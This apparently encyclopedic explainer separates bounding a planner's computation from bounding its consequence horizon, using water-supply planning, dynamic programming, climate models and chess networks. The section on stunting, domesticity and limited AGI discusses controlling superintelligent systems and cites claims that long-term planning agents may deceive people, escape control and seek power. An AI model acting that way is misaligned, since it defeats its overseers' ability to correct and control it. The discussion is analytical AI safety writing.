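# Bounding a planner's computation versus bounding the consequences of its plans

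## What is the difference between limiting a planner and limiting its plans?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a course of action by predicting where different courses would lead. Route finders, chess programs and warehouse schedulers all plan. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in planning because a system that plans well over long periods could change the world in ways its designers did not intend. One way to limit such a system is to restrict its computation, for instance by stopping it after an hour. Another is to restrict what its plans aim at and bring about, for instance by scoring plans only on their results over the next month. The two restrictions are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

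Suppose a city gives a program one hour to plan its water supply for the next fifty years. Using data on rainfall, population and pipes, the program produces a schedule of reservoirs, pumping stations and repairs, and halts at the end of the hour. The hour limits the program's computation, not the period its plan covers. The city wants a supply that lasts until 2076, so the program compares schedules by what each would deliver up to then. With ten minutes it might return a worse schedule, and with ten days a better one, but either schedule would still cover fifty years.

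A *plan* is a course of action that may include branches, such as building a pipeline only if a drought lasts into a second year. A *world model* is whatever the program uses to predict a plan's outcomes, here a set of equations for rainfall, demand and the decay of pipes. The *objective* is the function that scores the predicted outcomes, for example the value of the water delivered minus the cost. A *planner* is a process that takes a world model and an objective, examines possible plans and returns one. An *agent* also carries out plans, observes the results and often plans again.

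### Planning as a function of four inputs

One can write the plan that comes out as Plan(M, U, H, B). M is the world model and U the objective. H is the *consequence horizon*, which is how far into the future the outcomes that count in the objective extend. B is the computation budget. Strictly speaking H is a part of U, but writing it separately lets one vary it while everything else in the objective stays fixed. In the simplest case the planner works as follows:

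Plan(M, U, H, B) = the plan π in C(B) with the highest value of E_M[u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H | π]

Here u₁ is the score that U gives to the first year's outcomes, u₂ the score for the second year, and so on. E_M is the expected value according to the world model, and C(B) is the set of plans that the planner manages to examine within its budget. H sets the length of the sum, while B sets the size of the pool from which the planner picks. (A small budget may also force the planner to estimate the sum roughly, which affects the accuracy of the score but not the years it covers.)

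In an invented example, a field of new wells costs 20 million and brings benefits worth 8 million a year for ten years, after which the aquifer runs dry. A reservoir costs 200 million and brings 12 million a year for all fifty years. With H at ten years, the wells score 60 and the reservoir scores minus 80, so the planner returns the wells. With H at fifty years, the wells still score 60 but the reservoir scores 400, so the planner returns the reservoir. The planner does the same amount of work in both cases, because it examines two plans each time and multiplying a yearly figure by fifty takes no more work than multiplying it by ten. A higher B lets the planner also examine a reservoir combined with leak repairs, which costs 230 million and brings 14 million a year. Over fifty years this plan scores 470, so the planner returns it instead of the plain reservoir. Over ten years it scores minus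 90, so the planner still returns the wells despite the extra computing.

Any pairing of large and small values is therefore possible, and each has ordinary examples.

| | Short consequence horizon | Long consequence horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Small computation budget** | A delivery robot picks a way around a pedestrian in a fraction of a second | The city's program plans fifty years of water supply in an hour |
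| **Large computation budget** | A grid operator's computers search for hours for the cheapest way to run tomorrow's power stations | A research group runs simulations for months to plan the same fifty years of water supply |

*Agent Design Space*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, treats planning horizon and computational limits as separate design choices, two of ten dimensions along which agents differ. The horizon may be absent, fixed, finite but unknown in advance, or infinite. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has an infinite horizon because the robot must never fall over, however little time it has to choose each movement. The computational limits are time, memory and numerical accuracy. According to the same section, the dimensions interact. A designer can set the horizon H and the computation budget B to any pair of values, but the quality of the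 result will depend on both. A planner with a tiny budget and a huge horizon may return a bad fifty-year plan, but it will still have picked that plan for its fifty-year score.

The textbook defines the planning horizon as how far the agent "looks into the future" when deciding, which can refer to two different quantities. A chess program may simulate only ten moves ahead, although its objective is to win a game that lasts sixty. It judges the positions where the simulation stops with an *evaluation function*, a formula or learned estimate that scores a position without playing out the rest of the game. The ten moves are the program's search depth, which is part of B. H is the length of time the objective covers, which here is the whole game.

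The mathematics of idealized agents also separates how much an agent computes from how far ahead it plans. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) described AIXI, a theoretical agent acting in an environment it does not know beforehand. In each cycle, AIXI takes one action and receives one observation. It chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of rewards from the current cycle k to a final cycle m. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so Hutter constructed a bounded version, AIXItl, and argued that it is effectively more intelligent than any other agent limited to computing time t and program length l. AIXItl's own computing time is of the order t · 2^l, which does not include m. Hutter's main reason for keeping m finite was that the total reward might not converge as m goes to infinity, not that a finite m would help make the best policy computable. A later paper, *Computable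 Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), often uses "interaction step" where others use "time step", to make clear that these are not steps of computation.

### The limits in common use

A *computation limit* is any bound on the planning process. A runtime limit caps the seconds or processor cycles the planner can use. A memory limit caps how much it can store, and therefore how many unfinished plans it can compare at once. A limit on search depth caps the number of steps it simulates, and a limit on plans examined caps the number of candidates. Language models' computation is usually measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and produces. A token limit caps how much text the model can generate while working towards an answer. A planner can reach one of these limits well before the others. For example, a fast machine allowed a thousand plans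 and an hour of runtime may examine all thousand plans in the first minute.

The effect of a limit also depends on which computation it counts. *Agent Design Space* distinguishes the computation used to design an agent, the computation the agent does before it has to act, and the computation it does between observing its surroundings and acting. B covers only the work between the request and the answer, so the city's one-hour limit leaves out the weeks that engineers may have spent fitting the rainfall model.

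A *consequence limit* bounds what a plan aims at or causes. It may be a time window, which bounds H. It may limit the plan's *reach*, which is how far its effects extend other than in time, for example to one region or a set of systems the plan may touch. It may limit the size of a change, such as the volume of water the city may draw from a river. It may also limit *side effects*, which are changes that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes. If the objective counts only water delivered and money spent, a wetland that dries out below the new dam is a side effect.

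A plan can cause effects it doesn't aim at, as in the wetland example. An objective that counts only what comes out of the city's taps gives no weight to farms downstream, so the plan with the best score may ruin them. A rule that rejects every plan expected to lower the river by more than five percent limits the effect itself, at least as far as the world model predicts it correctly. Both are consequence limits, but the first is much weaker than it sounds. Similarly, the word *myopic* describes a system whose own objective counts only near-term outcomes, even if its work concerns the distant future. A program that earns its score today for an essay about the climate in 2100 is therefore myopic.

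### Three meanings of "deadline"

Much of the confusion comes in through the word "deadline". The *answer deadline* is the time by which the planner must return a plan, say five o'clock this afternoon. The *goal end date* is the time after which outcomes no longer count in the objective, in the city's case the end of 2076. Then there is the date on which someone switches the agent off, perhaps 2030, when the city replaces the software that runs its pumps. The answer deadline bounds B and the goal end date fixes H. The switch-off date bounds how long the agent can act, but it need not change either of them. A program that halts for good at five o'clock can still return a plan scored up to 2076, because contractors will build the reservoirs without it. (Nor do the effects of a plan stop at the goal end date: the dam will still be standing in 2077.)

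These differences can disappear in formal models. In Hutter's model, the number m is both the lifetime of the agent and the last cycle whose reward counts, so the goal end date and the switch-off date are the same by definition. This simplification is convenient for a theory of reward-seeking agents, but it does not carry over to a city, where outcomes can count toward the objective long after the software is gone.

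The deadline for an answer also doesn't have to be a fixed time. *Agent Design Space* describes anytime algorithms, which keep the best solution found so far and can return it at any moment. More computation improves the solution, but delay reduces its value. In the textbook's worked example, the agent does best to act after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units the result is worse than if it had acted immediately on its first guess.

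Sometimes the dates in a plan determine when the planner must finish. Standard temporal planning, which deals with actions in time, assumes that the planner finishes before the clock starts. In a newer variant, situated temporal planning, the clock runs while the planner works, and the planner must complete the whole plan before the first action begins. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) explains that each action has a latest start time, which creates a deadline for the planning. The planner may not know that deadline, because it does not yet know which actions the finished plan will contain. In one of the paper's examples, a planner that divides its time equally between a train plan and a taxi plan is certain to fail, because neither plan is ready in time to act.

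*Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) relaxes the requirement of a complete plan. In its example, a truck is backing towards a self-driving car, and the car should probably move out of the way now and work out its route later. The paper's algorithm can start acting before it finishes planning, and it outperformed situated planning under strong time pressure.

These cases show that a plan's content can limit the computation behind it by setting the date by which the plan must begin. A fifty-year water plan whose first step is a land auction at noon tomorrow leaves less time for planning than a one-week plan that starts on Friday.

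### Stunting, domesticity and limited AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a similar distinction to the literature on AI safety in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted the ways of controlling a machine much more intelligent than people into two classes. Capability control, which includes "stunting", restricts what the system can do, and motivation selection, which includes "domesticity", shapes its goals.

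Stunting means limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Bostrom's examples of the first are slow hardware and hardware that is short on memory, both of which limit computation. Withholding information leaves B unchanged but makes M less informed. Bostrom doubted that this would work against a superintelligence, because a shrewd enough reasoner with only a database on peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about human science, its instruments and the societies that produced them. He also argued that a system stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software. He still thought hardware limits could be useful during development, when they could slow a system's growth and let its builders test it at several levels of ability.

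Domesticity means giving the system final goals that limit its ambitions and activities to a small scale, a narrow context and a limited set of means. Bostrom thought such goals might be easier to write down than a full account of how a superintelligence should behave. His example is a question-answering system, an "oracle", whose goal is to answer correctly while minimizing its impact, apart from the impact of giving accurate and non-manipulative answers. The hard part is measuring impact, because a measure that disagrees with human judgement about which changes are large will lead to bad trade-offs.

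Stunting and domesticity correspond only roughly to computation limits and consequence limits, because what a limit bounds is a separate question from where its designer puts it. Two of Bostrom's proposals show this. One scheme rewards the system with tokens. The first token brings 99 percent of the highest score the system could ever reach, the second brings 99 percent of what remains, and so on. The first two tokens together carry 99.99 percent of the total, so the system could gain almost nothing from a long-term plan that puts the next token at risk. Bostrom classifies this scheme as an incentive, under capability control, yet it works by shortening the effective consequence horizon. The other proposal concerns the oracle, whose goal might include a computation limit, in the form of a clause that it use no more than a fixed number of computational steps. A timer outside the program would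 stop it at the limit, whereas the clause only gives the program a reason to stop, and Bostrom worried that concepts in such a clause might shift if the system revised its basic picture of the world.

A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the same chapter, explains why these are the options. An agent does something because it has a goal and has determined that the act will achieve it, so one can change what it does by changing the goal or how it determines things. The reader adds a third option, changing the world so that different acts achieve the goal. In the notation above, the first option changes U (which contains H), the second changes M or B, and the third leaves the planner's design alone.

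In *Limited AGI*, a short page on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities across many domains) may need only limited material and cognitive powers if it carries out only tasks of limited scope. If so, an AGI with a modest goal can work under a tight computation limit, which is a reason to limit both its goals and its computation. Yudkowsky sums up the approach as "don't run the search", because leaving a dangerous line of reasoning unexplored is safer than exploring it and relying on it to produce a good answer.

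Yudkowsky also named obstacles to limiting a system. More power and intelligence help with nearly any goal, so a system will tend to acquire them unless its designers counter that tendency in many places. Particular abilities are also hard to remove, because a general system has no separate module for thinking about cars that designers could weaken without affecting how it thinks about planes. Yudkowsky then described two ideas as hybrids of limitation and alignment, the effort to give a system the right goals. In "taskishness", every part of the system tries to do only a bounded amount. In low impact, a penalty on change would give the system a reason to avoid larger plans. Both limit the consequences of the system's plans by changing what it tries to do.

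Anyone proposing regulation has to choose between the same quantities. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that "long-term planning agents" have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. It proposes forbidding developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability, and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. The proposal therefore defines the class by its consequence horizon but enforces the rule through resources. Developers spend those resources before the agent receives its first request, so the controls would not limit B, and an existing agent could still plan fifty years ahead in an hour.

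## Why can an hour of computing produce a plan for decades?

A planner can predict events without waiting for them to happen. To work out how much water a reservoir will hold next year, the city's program adds the expected inflow and subtracts the expected demand. It does the same arithmetic whether a step covers one year or ten. The time needed to evaluate a plan is therefore the number of steps in the prediction times the computing time per step, however long the plan takes to carry out. At a microsecond per step, a fifty-year plan in yearly steps takes 50 microseconds to evaluate, while a plan for tomorrow in one-second steps has 86,400 steps and takes more than a thousand times as long.

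Choosing among plans takes far more computation than evaluating one, because each additional decision multiplies the number of possible plans. Planners reduce this computation by taking larger steps and by reusing results, including results computed long before the request arrived.

### Larger steps

Fifty years contain about 18,260 days but only ten five-year periods. With ten options at each decision, daily planning allows 10^18,260 different plans, while planning in five-year periods allows 10^10. A computer that checks a million plans a second can check all 10^10 in under three hours. Planning in longer periods loses detail, so the model omits a drought that lasts one summer unless the designer includes its average effect.

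A step can also be a whole project. "Build the northern reservoir" might cover eight years and thousands of smaller decisions about surveys, contracts and concrete. If the city has twenty possible projects and a plan is a sequence of six, with repeats allowed, there are 20^6, or 64 million, possible plans. The same computer can check them all in about a minute. For each project, the planner needs estimates of the duration, the cost and the state of the water system afterwards. If the reservoir takes fifteen years instead of eight, the plan assumes the wrong starting conditions for every later step. The plan also leaves the smaller decisions open, so whoever carries it out will have to do more planning later.

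*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) explores a more experimental kind of abstraction in chess. It treats planning as movement through an embedding space, in which a neural network represents each position as a point. The aim is to search more efficiently than engines that examine millions of positions.

### Working backwards from the last year

Suppose the city makes one decision a year from 2027 to 2076, each time choosing among ten options. At the start of each year the water system is in one of 100 states, each combining one of ten storage levels with one of ten pipe conditions. The world model gives the next state for every state and option. Fifty decisions with ten options each make 10^50 possible sequences. At a million a second, checking them all would take about 3 × 10^36 years.

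*Backward induction* finds the best plan without listing the sequences. It starts with 2076, the last year that counts. For each of the 100 states, the planner compares the ten options by their score in that year alone, then stores the best option and its score. Next it moves to 2075. An option's score is now the score for 2075 plus the stored value of the state to which the option leads. In symbols:

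V_t(s) = the highest value, over the options a, of u_t(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) is the best total the city can still achieve from state s at the start of year t. The term u_t(s, a) is the score for year t if the city chooses option a, and s′ is the state that follows. Since nothing after 2076 counts, V_2077 is zero for every state.

In 2075, for example, with storage low and the pipes old, doing nothing scores 8 that year and leads to a state with a stored value of 5, for a total of 13. Repairing the pipes scores only 6 but leads to a state worth 9, for a total of 15, so the planner stores "repair" and the value 15. When it reaches 2074, it can use that 15 without looking at 2076 again. Each year takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 evaluations, so fifty years take 50,000. At a million evaluations a second, the planner finishes in 0.05 seconds.

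The shortcut loses nothing, provided that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. There are 10^23 sequences of decisions between 2027 and the start of 2050, but each ends in one of only 100 states. Sequences that end in the same state have the same best continuation, so the planner needs to work it out only once for each state.

If rainfall is random, an option can lead to several states, and the planner averages over their stored values. In the worst case, every option can lead to all 100 states, which raises the count to 5 million and the time to five seconds. According to *CSE 542*, Jamieson's university course on reinforcement learning, backward induction over H steps, S states and A options takes on the order of H·S²·A operations, or H·S·A when each option leads to only a few states. Either way, doubling the horizon only doubles the work.

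The number of states limits planning more than the length of the plan does. If the city tracked ten features of its water system at ten levels each, there would be ten billion states. Backward induction would need 5 trillion evaluations for the full plan, which would take about 58 days. Even a one-year plan would take 28 hours, so an hour would still be too short.

A theoretical result is consistent with this. RL Theory's lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* consider methods that guarantee a nearly optimal plan for any problem whose transitions come as a table. Every such method needs at least on the order of S²·A operations on some problems with S states and A actions, because it has to read the table to find out where the actions lead. The horizon doesn't appear in this lower bound. The notes also warn that planning can remain provably very hard even when a model describes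 its many states compactly through separate features, as the city's would.

### Horizons without an end

Some objectives have no end date and usually discount the future instead, so each year counts slightly less than the one before. With a yearly discount factor γ of 0.98, next year's score counts for 98 percent of this year's, and the year after that for about 96 percent. If each year's score lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 50. Jamieson calls this number the effective horizon. At a discount factor of 0.998, it is 500 years.

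*Value iteration* solves this problem by repeated sweeps. The planner starts by giving every state a value of zero. In each sweep, it goes through every option in every state, adds the year's score to γ times the current value of the next state, and keeps the best result as the state's new value. After k sweeps, each value is the best discounted total for k years. It is off by at most γ^k/(1 − γ), the most that all the years beyond k could contribute.

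To bring the error within 1 percent of the maximum possible value, γ^k must be at most 0.01. This takes about 228 sweeps when γ is 0.98 and about 2,300 when γ is 0.998. With the city's 100 states and ten options, each sweep takes 1,000 evaluations.

| Method | Horizon | Evaluations | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every sequence | 50 years | 10^50 | About 3 × 10^36 years |
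| Backward induction | 50 years | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| Backward induction | 500 years | 500,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| Value iteration, γ = 0.98 | Endless, effectively 50 years | 228,000 | 0.23 seconds |
| Value iteration, γ = 0.998 | Endless, effectively 500 years | 2.3 million | 2.3 seconds |

The values are within 1 percent, but a plan based on them can be much worse. RL Theory proves that choosing the best-looking option under values that are wrong by ε can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ), and shows with a two-state example that this bound is tight. At γ = 0.98, the loss can be 98 times the error in the values, so a 1 percent error guarantees almost nothing about the plan. To guarantee a plan within 1 percent of the maximum, the planner needs about 455 sweeps at γ = 0.98 and about 5,750 at γ = 0.998, and the longer run still takes less than six seconds.

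For some problems a planner can solve for an endless horizon with a formula instead of sweeps. The simplest formula is the sum above, which values a benefit of 1 million a year forever, discounted at 0.98, at 50 million. A similar formula gives the value of any fixed rule for choosing options. If u lists the yearly scores of the states under that rule, and P the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the values V satisfy V = u + γPV. Rearranging gives V = (I − γP)^(−1)u, where I is the identity matrix. Jamieson proves that an equation of this kind always has exactly one solution. For the city, this means solving 100 equations with 100 unknowns, whether the effective horizon is 50 years or 500. *Policy iteration* finds the best rule by solving these equations for one rule, improving the rule wherever another option has a higher value, and repeating until nothing improves.

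Other problems have no list of states at all. RL Theory's example is *linear-quadratic regulation*, in which the system changes linearly and the penalties are squares. Suppose a reservoir is x metres away from its target level, and the city can correct the level by u metres a year. The next year's deviation is x + u, and the yearly penalty is x² + u², forever and without discounting. If the lowest possible total penalty has the form p·x², then p must satisfy

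p·x² = the lowest value, over all corrections u, of x² + u² + p·(x + u)²

The best correction is u = −p·x/(1 + p). Substituting this into the equation gives p² = p + 1, so p is about 1.618. Solving this one quadratic equation therefore shows that the city should correct about 62 percent of the deviation in every future year.

### Evaluation functions

The values that backward induction stores are perfect evaluation functions. Once the planner has V_2032 for every state, it can plan in detail through 2031 and add the stored value of the state it reaches. The result is the best plan up to 2076, found without simulating 2032 or any later year.

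Most real problems have too many states for planners to compute exact values, so they use estimates. They score a plan as u₁ + … + u_d + V̂(s_d), where d is the search depth and V̂ is the evaluation function. For the city, V̂ might depend on storage capacity, the condition of the pipes and the groundwater left in 2032. If V̂ includes the full value of groundwater over the following decades, the planner may ration wells now even though it simulates only five years. A safety measure that cuts the search depth to a dozen steps therefore doesn't remove any long-term considerations in the evaluation function.

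Chess programs have used both handmade and learned evaluation functions. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined handmade evaluation with deep search. So did early versions of Stockfish, now the leading chess engine. AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. Modern Stockfish keeps the traditional search but evaluates positions with a small neural network.

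A longer horizon requires a more accurate value estimate, as the bound on value errors shows. At a discount factor of 0.998, the bound multiplies the error by 998, about ten times as much as at 0.98. If V̂ comes from training rather than from sweeps, an extra minute of runtime may do little to reduce the error.

### A climate plan for several centuries

Economists have planned on this scale since the early 1990s, when William Nordhaus built DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, to find climate policies that maximize human welfare over centuries. Its objective is the sum of each generation's welfare, weighted by population and discounted over time. As *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions* explains, the planner chooses the savings rate and how far the world cuts its emissions. The model then calculates the resulting output, emissions, temperatures and damage.

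Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) report in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* that the 2023 version of the DICE model solves eleven scenarios over 500 years in 12 seconds on a high-end 2021 PC. The 1992 version had less than half as many variables and equations, but took 180 times as long on the computers and software of its day. If that figure refers to the same standard run, the 1992 version took 36 minutes, which is still less than an hour.

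The documentation gives different horizons. The 2016 version in GAMS's *nordhausdice.py* has 100 five-year periods, or 500 years. The example in *DICEModel.jl*, a port of the 2023 version to another programming language, uses 81 periods, which suggests a horizon closer to 400 years.

The planner makes two choices in each of 100 periods, so it has to set 200 numbers. Even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10^200 combinations. The solver avoids checking them all by repeatedly replacing the model's curved equations with straight-line approximations, solving the easier problem, and using the answer to improve the policy. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that this algorithm doesn't guarantee the best possible policy, although they have seen no sign of a better solution in years of using it.

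DICE is fast largely because it is small. It moves in five-year steps and represents everything people produce as a single good. Full climate models are too complex for this kind of optimization, so DICE uses a handful of equations for carbon and temperature. Another hour of computing would not fix the model's weaknesses. Its carbon equations follow the historical record closely but match the full models poorly for very large bursts of emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on their equation for climate damage, which they fitted to warming of between 1 and 4 °C. They also concede that many of the model's long-run projections rest on very thin evidence.

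The objective also gives the distant future little weight. DICE discounts welfare by 1 percent a year, and economic growth adds a further discount on goods. Welfare a century from now counts about 37 percent as much as welfare today, and welfare in 500 years counts 0.7 percent as much. The later centuries therefore influence the policy much less than the 500-year horizon suggests.

### Chess without search

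Backward induction gives the city a table of 5,000 entries, one for every state in every year. Anyone with this table can look up the best option for the current year, taking account of everything up to 2076. This takes a single lookup because the planner has already done the computing. Chess has far too many positions for such a table, but a neural network can learn to approximate one.

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess. They ran the chess engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days, or 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models,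 to predict the estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained on 128 of Google's specialized chips.

During a game, the network predicts the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction without working through the opponent's replies. A move takes 57 milliseconds on average, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds when it spends 50 milliseconds on each legal move. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had occurred in its training data, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

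The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings aren't comparable, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that the evidence doesn't justify the word "grandmaster". Online chess ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings, and no one has evaluated these networks in games at classical time limits.

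The program also used some search. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the network couldn't tell a win in three moves from a win in five. In winning positions it sometimes switched between winning plans, and could draw or even lose as a result. To prevent this, the researchers checked with the chess engine Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99 percent, and if Stockfish confirmed those scores, they played its choice. An evaluation function can therefore contain a lot of information about the long run, but a program that relies on it may still fail to complete a plan if every route to the goal has the same value.

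Search still improves play when a program has time. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela Chess Zero's value network was rated 2418 when it only compared the positions one move ahead, and Leela reached 2858 with 400 simulations per move. (A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent.) *CHSM8* (2026) reports that another model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on the engines' own rating list as of April 2026. Those ratings use a different scale from Lichess's, so they can't be compared directly with 2895, but no one claims that the searchless networks have caught up.

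Chess networks now need much less computation to choose a move. For *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions for each move. The new network picks a move in one pass, without search, using 7.6 billion arithmetic operations. It was rated 2374, while the largest network of 2024 was rated 2299 and needs 427 billion operations per move. In early experiments, changing the type of network that played the training games made almost no difference, so Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the searching player matters far more.

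Attempts to go beyond the stored search have brought smaller gains. Miłosz and colleagues trained a network of the same kind further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Training a comparison network on puzzles alone improved its tactics but lowered its rating by roughly 260 points. Ruoss and colleagues had thought a network trained to imitate Stockfish was unlikely to become much stronger than Stockfish.

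A network that does no explicit search may still look ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that a Leela chess network represents later moves of the winning line within a single pass and uses them to choose the first move. In some puzzles, the right move appeared in the middle layers, but the last layers replaced it with a safer one. When the researchers shifted the network's internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The network therefore still did some planning without the search procedure, though not all of that planning affected the move it played.

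A limit on runtime does not count any of this computation. A rule that allowed a tenth of a second per move would, on average, admit the network of Ruoss and colleagues without counting the 24 years of Stockfish's time or the training on 128 chips. A stricter rule can fail within two years. A cap of 10 billion operations per move would have excluded all three networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained for their main results, the smallest of which uses 14.2 billion, but it would not exclude the stronger network that Monroe and colleagues published in 2026.

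The city's one-hour limit does not count work done in advance, which could include much more than fitting a rainfall model. The engineers could spend a month simulating thousands of possible fifty-year futures and train an evaluation function on the results. When a request came in, the program would simulate only a few years, add the function's estimate for the remaining years and finish within minutes.

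## When does limited computing shorten a plan's horizon?

Backward induction, larger steps and evaluation functions all save a planner from working through the future one decision at a time. A planner that can't use any of them has to search forward from the present, so limiting its computation limits how far ahead it plans.

### The cost of searching forward

Forward search tries every option in the current situation, then every option in each situation that results, and so on. With b options at each step, searching d steps ahead means examining b^d sequences. At a million evaluations a second, the city's program can make 3.6 billion evaluations in its hour. With ten options a year, nine years of decisions make a billion sequences, which take about 17 minutes to evaluate, but adding a tenth year makes ten billion, which take almost three hours. The program can therefore search only as far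 as 2035.

Extra time helps very little, because each further year multiplies the work by ten. Reducing the number of options helps more.

| Time at a million evaluations a second | Years reached with ten options a year | Years reached with three options a year |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 6 | 12 |
| One minute | 7 | 16 |
| One hour | 9 | 20 |
| One day | 10 | 22 |
| One year | 13 | 28 |

Programs can also skip branches that can't affect the choice. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard method for two-player games such as chess, examines about b^(d/2) positions in the best case. This lets a program search twice as deep with the same computation, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

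Whether limited computing shortens a plan's horizon depends on how the planner treats the years after its search stops. The wells cost 20 million to build and provide benefits of 8 million a year for ten years, while the reservoir costs 200 million and provides 12 million a year for fifty. If the planner counts only the first nine years of benefits, the wells score 52 million and the reservoir scores minus 92 million. It chooses the wells, as it would if the objective ended in 2035, even though the objective runs to 2076. It also leaves out the loss from the aquifer running dry, which happens one year beyond the period it searched.

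Now suppose the program adds an estimate of what each project is still worth after nine years. The reservoir has 41 years left, worth 492 million, and the wells have one year left, worth 8 million. The totals are now 400 million for the reservoir and 60 million for the wells, the same as in a full fifty-year calculation, so the program chooses the reservoir even though it has searched no further than before.

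Forward search takes more computation when outcomes are uncertain. If each of the ten options can lead to any of 100 states, depending on rainfall, each year has 1,000 branches instead of ten, and the program can search only three years ahead in the hour. If there are ten billion possible states, it can't even list the possible results of a single decision in that time.

In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) describe a planner whose computation does not grow with the number of states. (A Markov decision process is a set of states and options, with a score for each choice and probabilities for the state that follows.) For each option, the planner draws a fixed number C of random next states from a simulator. It does the same from each of those states, down to a depth d. Then it works back towards the present,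 averaging over the samples for each option and keeping the option with the best average. This works because the accuracy of an average depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, as in opinion polls.

The method takes on the order of (b·C)^d simulator calls, regardless of the number of states. With ten options and ten samples for each, the city's program can look four years ahead in under two minutes, even with ten billion states. Backward induction would need 28 hours for a single year. But looking a fifth year ahead would take sparse sampling almost three hours. Ten samples also give only a rough average, and guaranteeing a nearly optimal plan requires far more. Kearns and colleagues also proved that, for any planner that learns about the world only through a simulator, the number of calls grows exponentially with the horizon on some problems. Planning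 over a long horizon with many states therefore requires some further structure in the problem, since the number of states makes backward induction too slow and the long horizon makes sparse sampling too slow.

### Short horizons for inaccurate models

Sometimes a shorter horizon gives a better plan even when computing is unlimited. Suppose the city has misjudged the rainfall, and the reservoir will bring in 3 million a year instead of the expected 12. Over fifty years the reservoir will lose 50 million, while the wells will still gain 60 million. With the mistaken model, a fifty-year planner picks the reservoir, but a ten-year planner picks the wells, which leaves the city 110 million better off over the fifty years. If the model had been right, the ten-year planner's choice would have cost the city 340 million.

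The mistake has a larger effect over the longer horizon because it accumulates. An error of 1 million a year in the reservoir's benefits changes its ten-year score by 10 million and its fifty-year score by 50 million.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this effect in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their planner estimates its model from a limited number of observations and may plan with a lower discount factor than the true objective's. They proved a bound on the resulting loss, which has two parts. The first comes from ignoring the later years. If yearly scores lie between 0 and 1 and the planner uses a discount factor of 0.9 instead of the true 0.98, its effective horizon falls from 50 years to 10, and this part is at most 50 − 10 = 40. The second comes from errors in the model. It grows with the square of the planner's effective horizon, so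 the multiplier is 2,500 at 50 years and 100 at 10. It shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

Jiang and colleagues explain the second part as overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit quirks in its data. They count the decision rules that could be optimal under some possible model, given the scores and the discount factor. When the discount factor is zero, only the current year matters, so there is just one such rule (apart from ties), and errors about what happens next can't affect the planner's choice. The count rises with the discount factor, and each additional rule might look best only because of a quirk in the data.

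In their experiments, they generated small decision problems at random, drew sample transitions from each, and planned on the estimated models with different discount factors. They scored the plans in the true problem at the full horizon. With little data, a horizon shorter than the true one did best, and the best horizon moved closer to the true one as the data increased. The problems were tiny and the planner knew the rewards exactly, so the results can't be used to decide how many years a city should plan for. They do give designers a reason other than saving computation to shorten a planner's horizon, though that reason becomes weaker as the model improves.

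### Choosing which computations to make

A planner short of computing time can look less far ahead, but it can also consider fewer options, take larger steps or accept rougher estimates. The best combination depends on the problem, and in principle a planner could use part of its time to work out how to use the rest.

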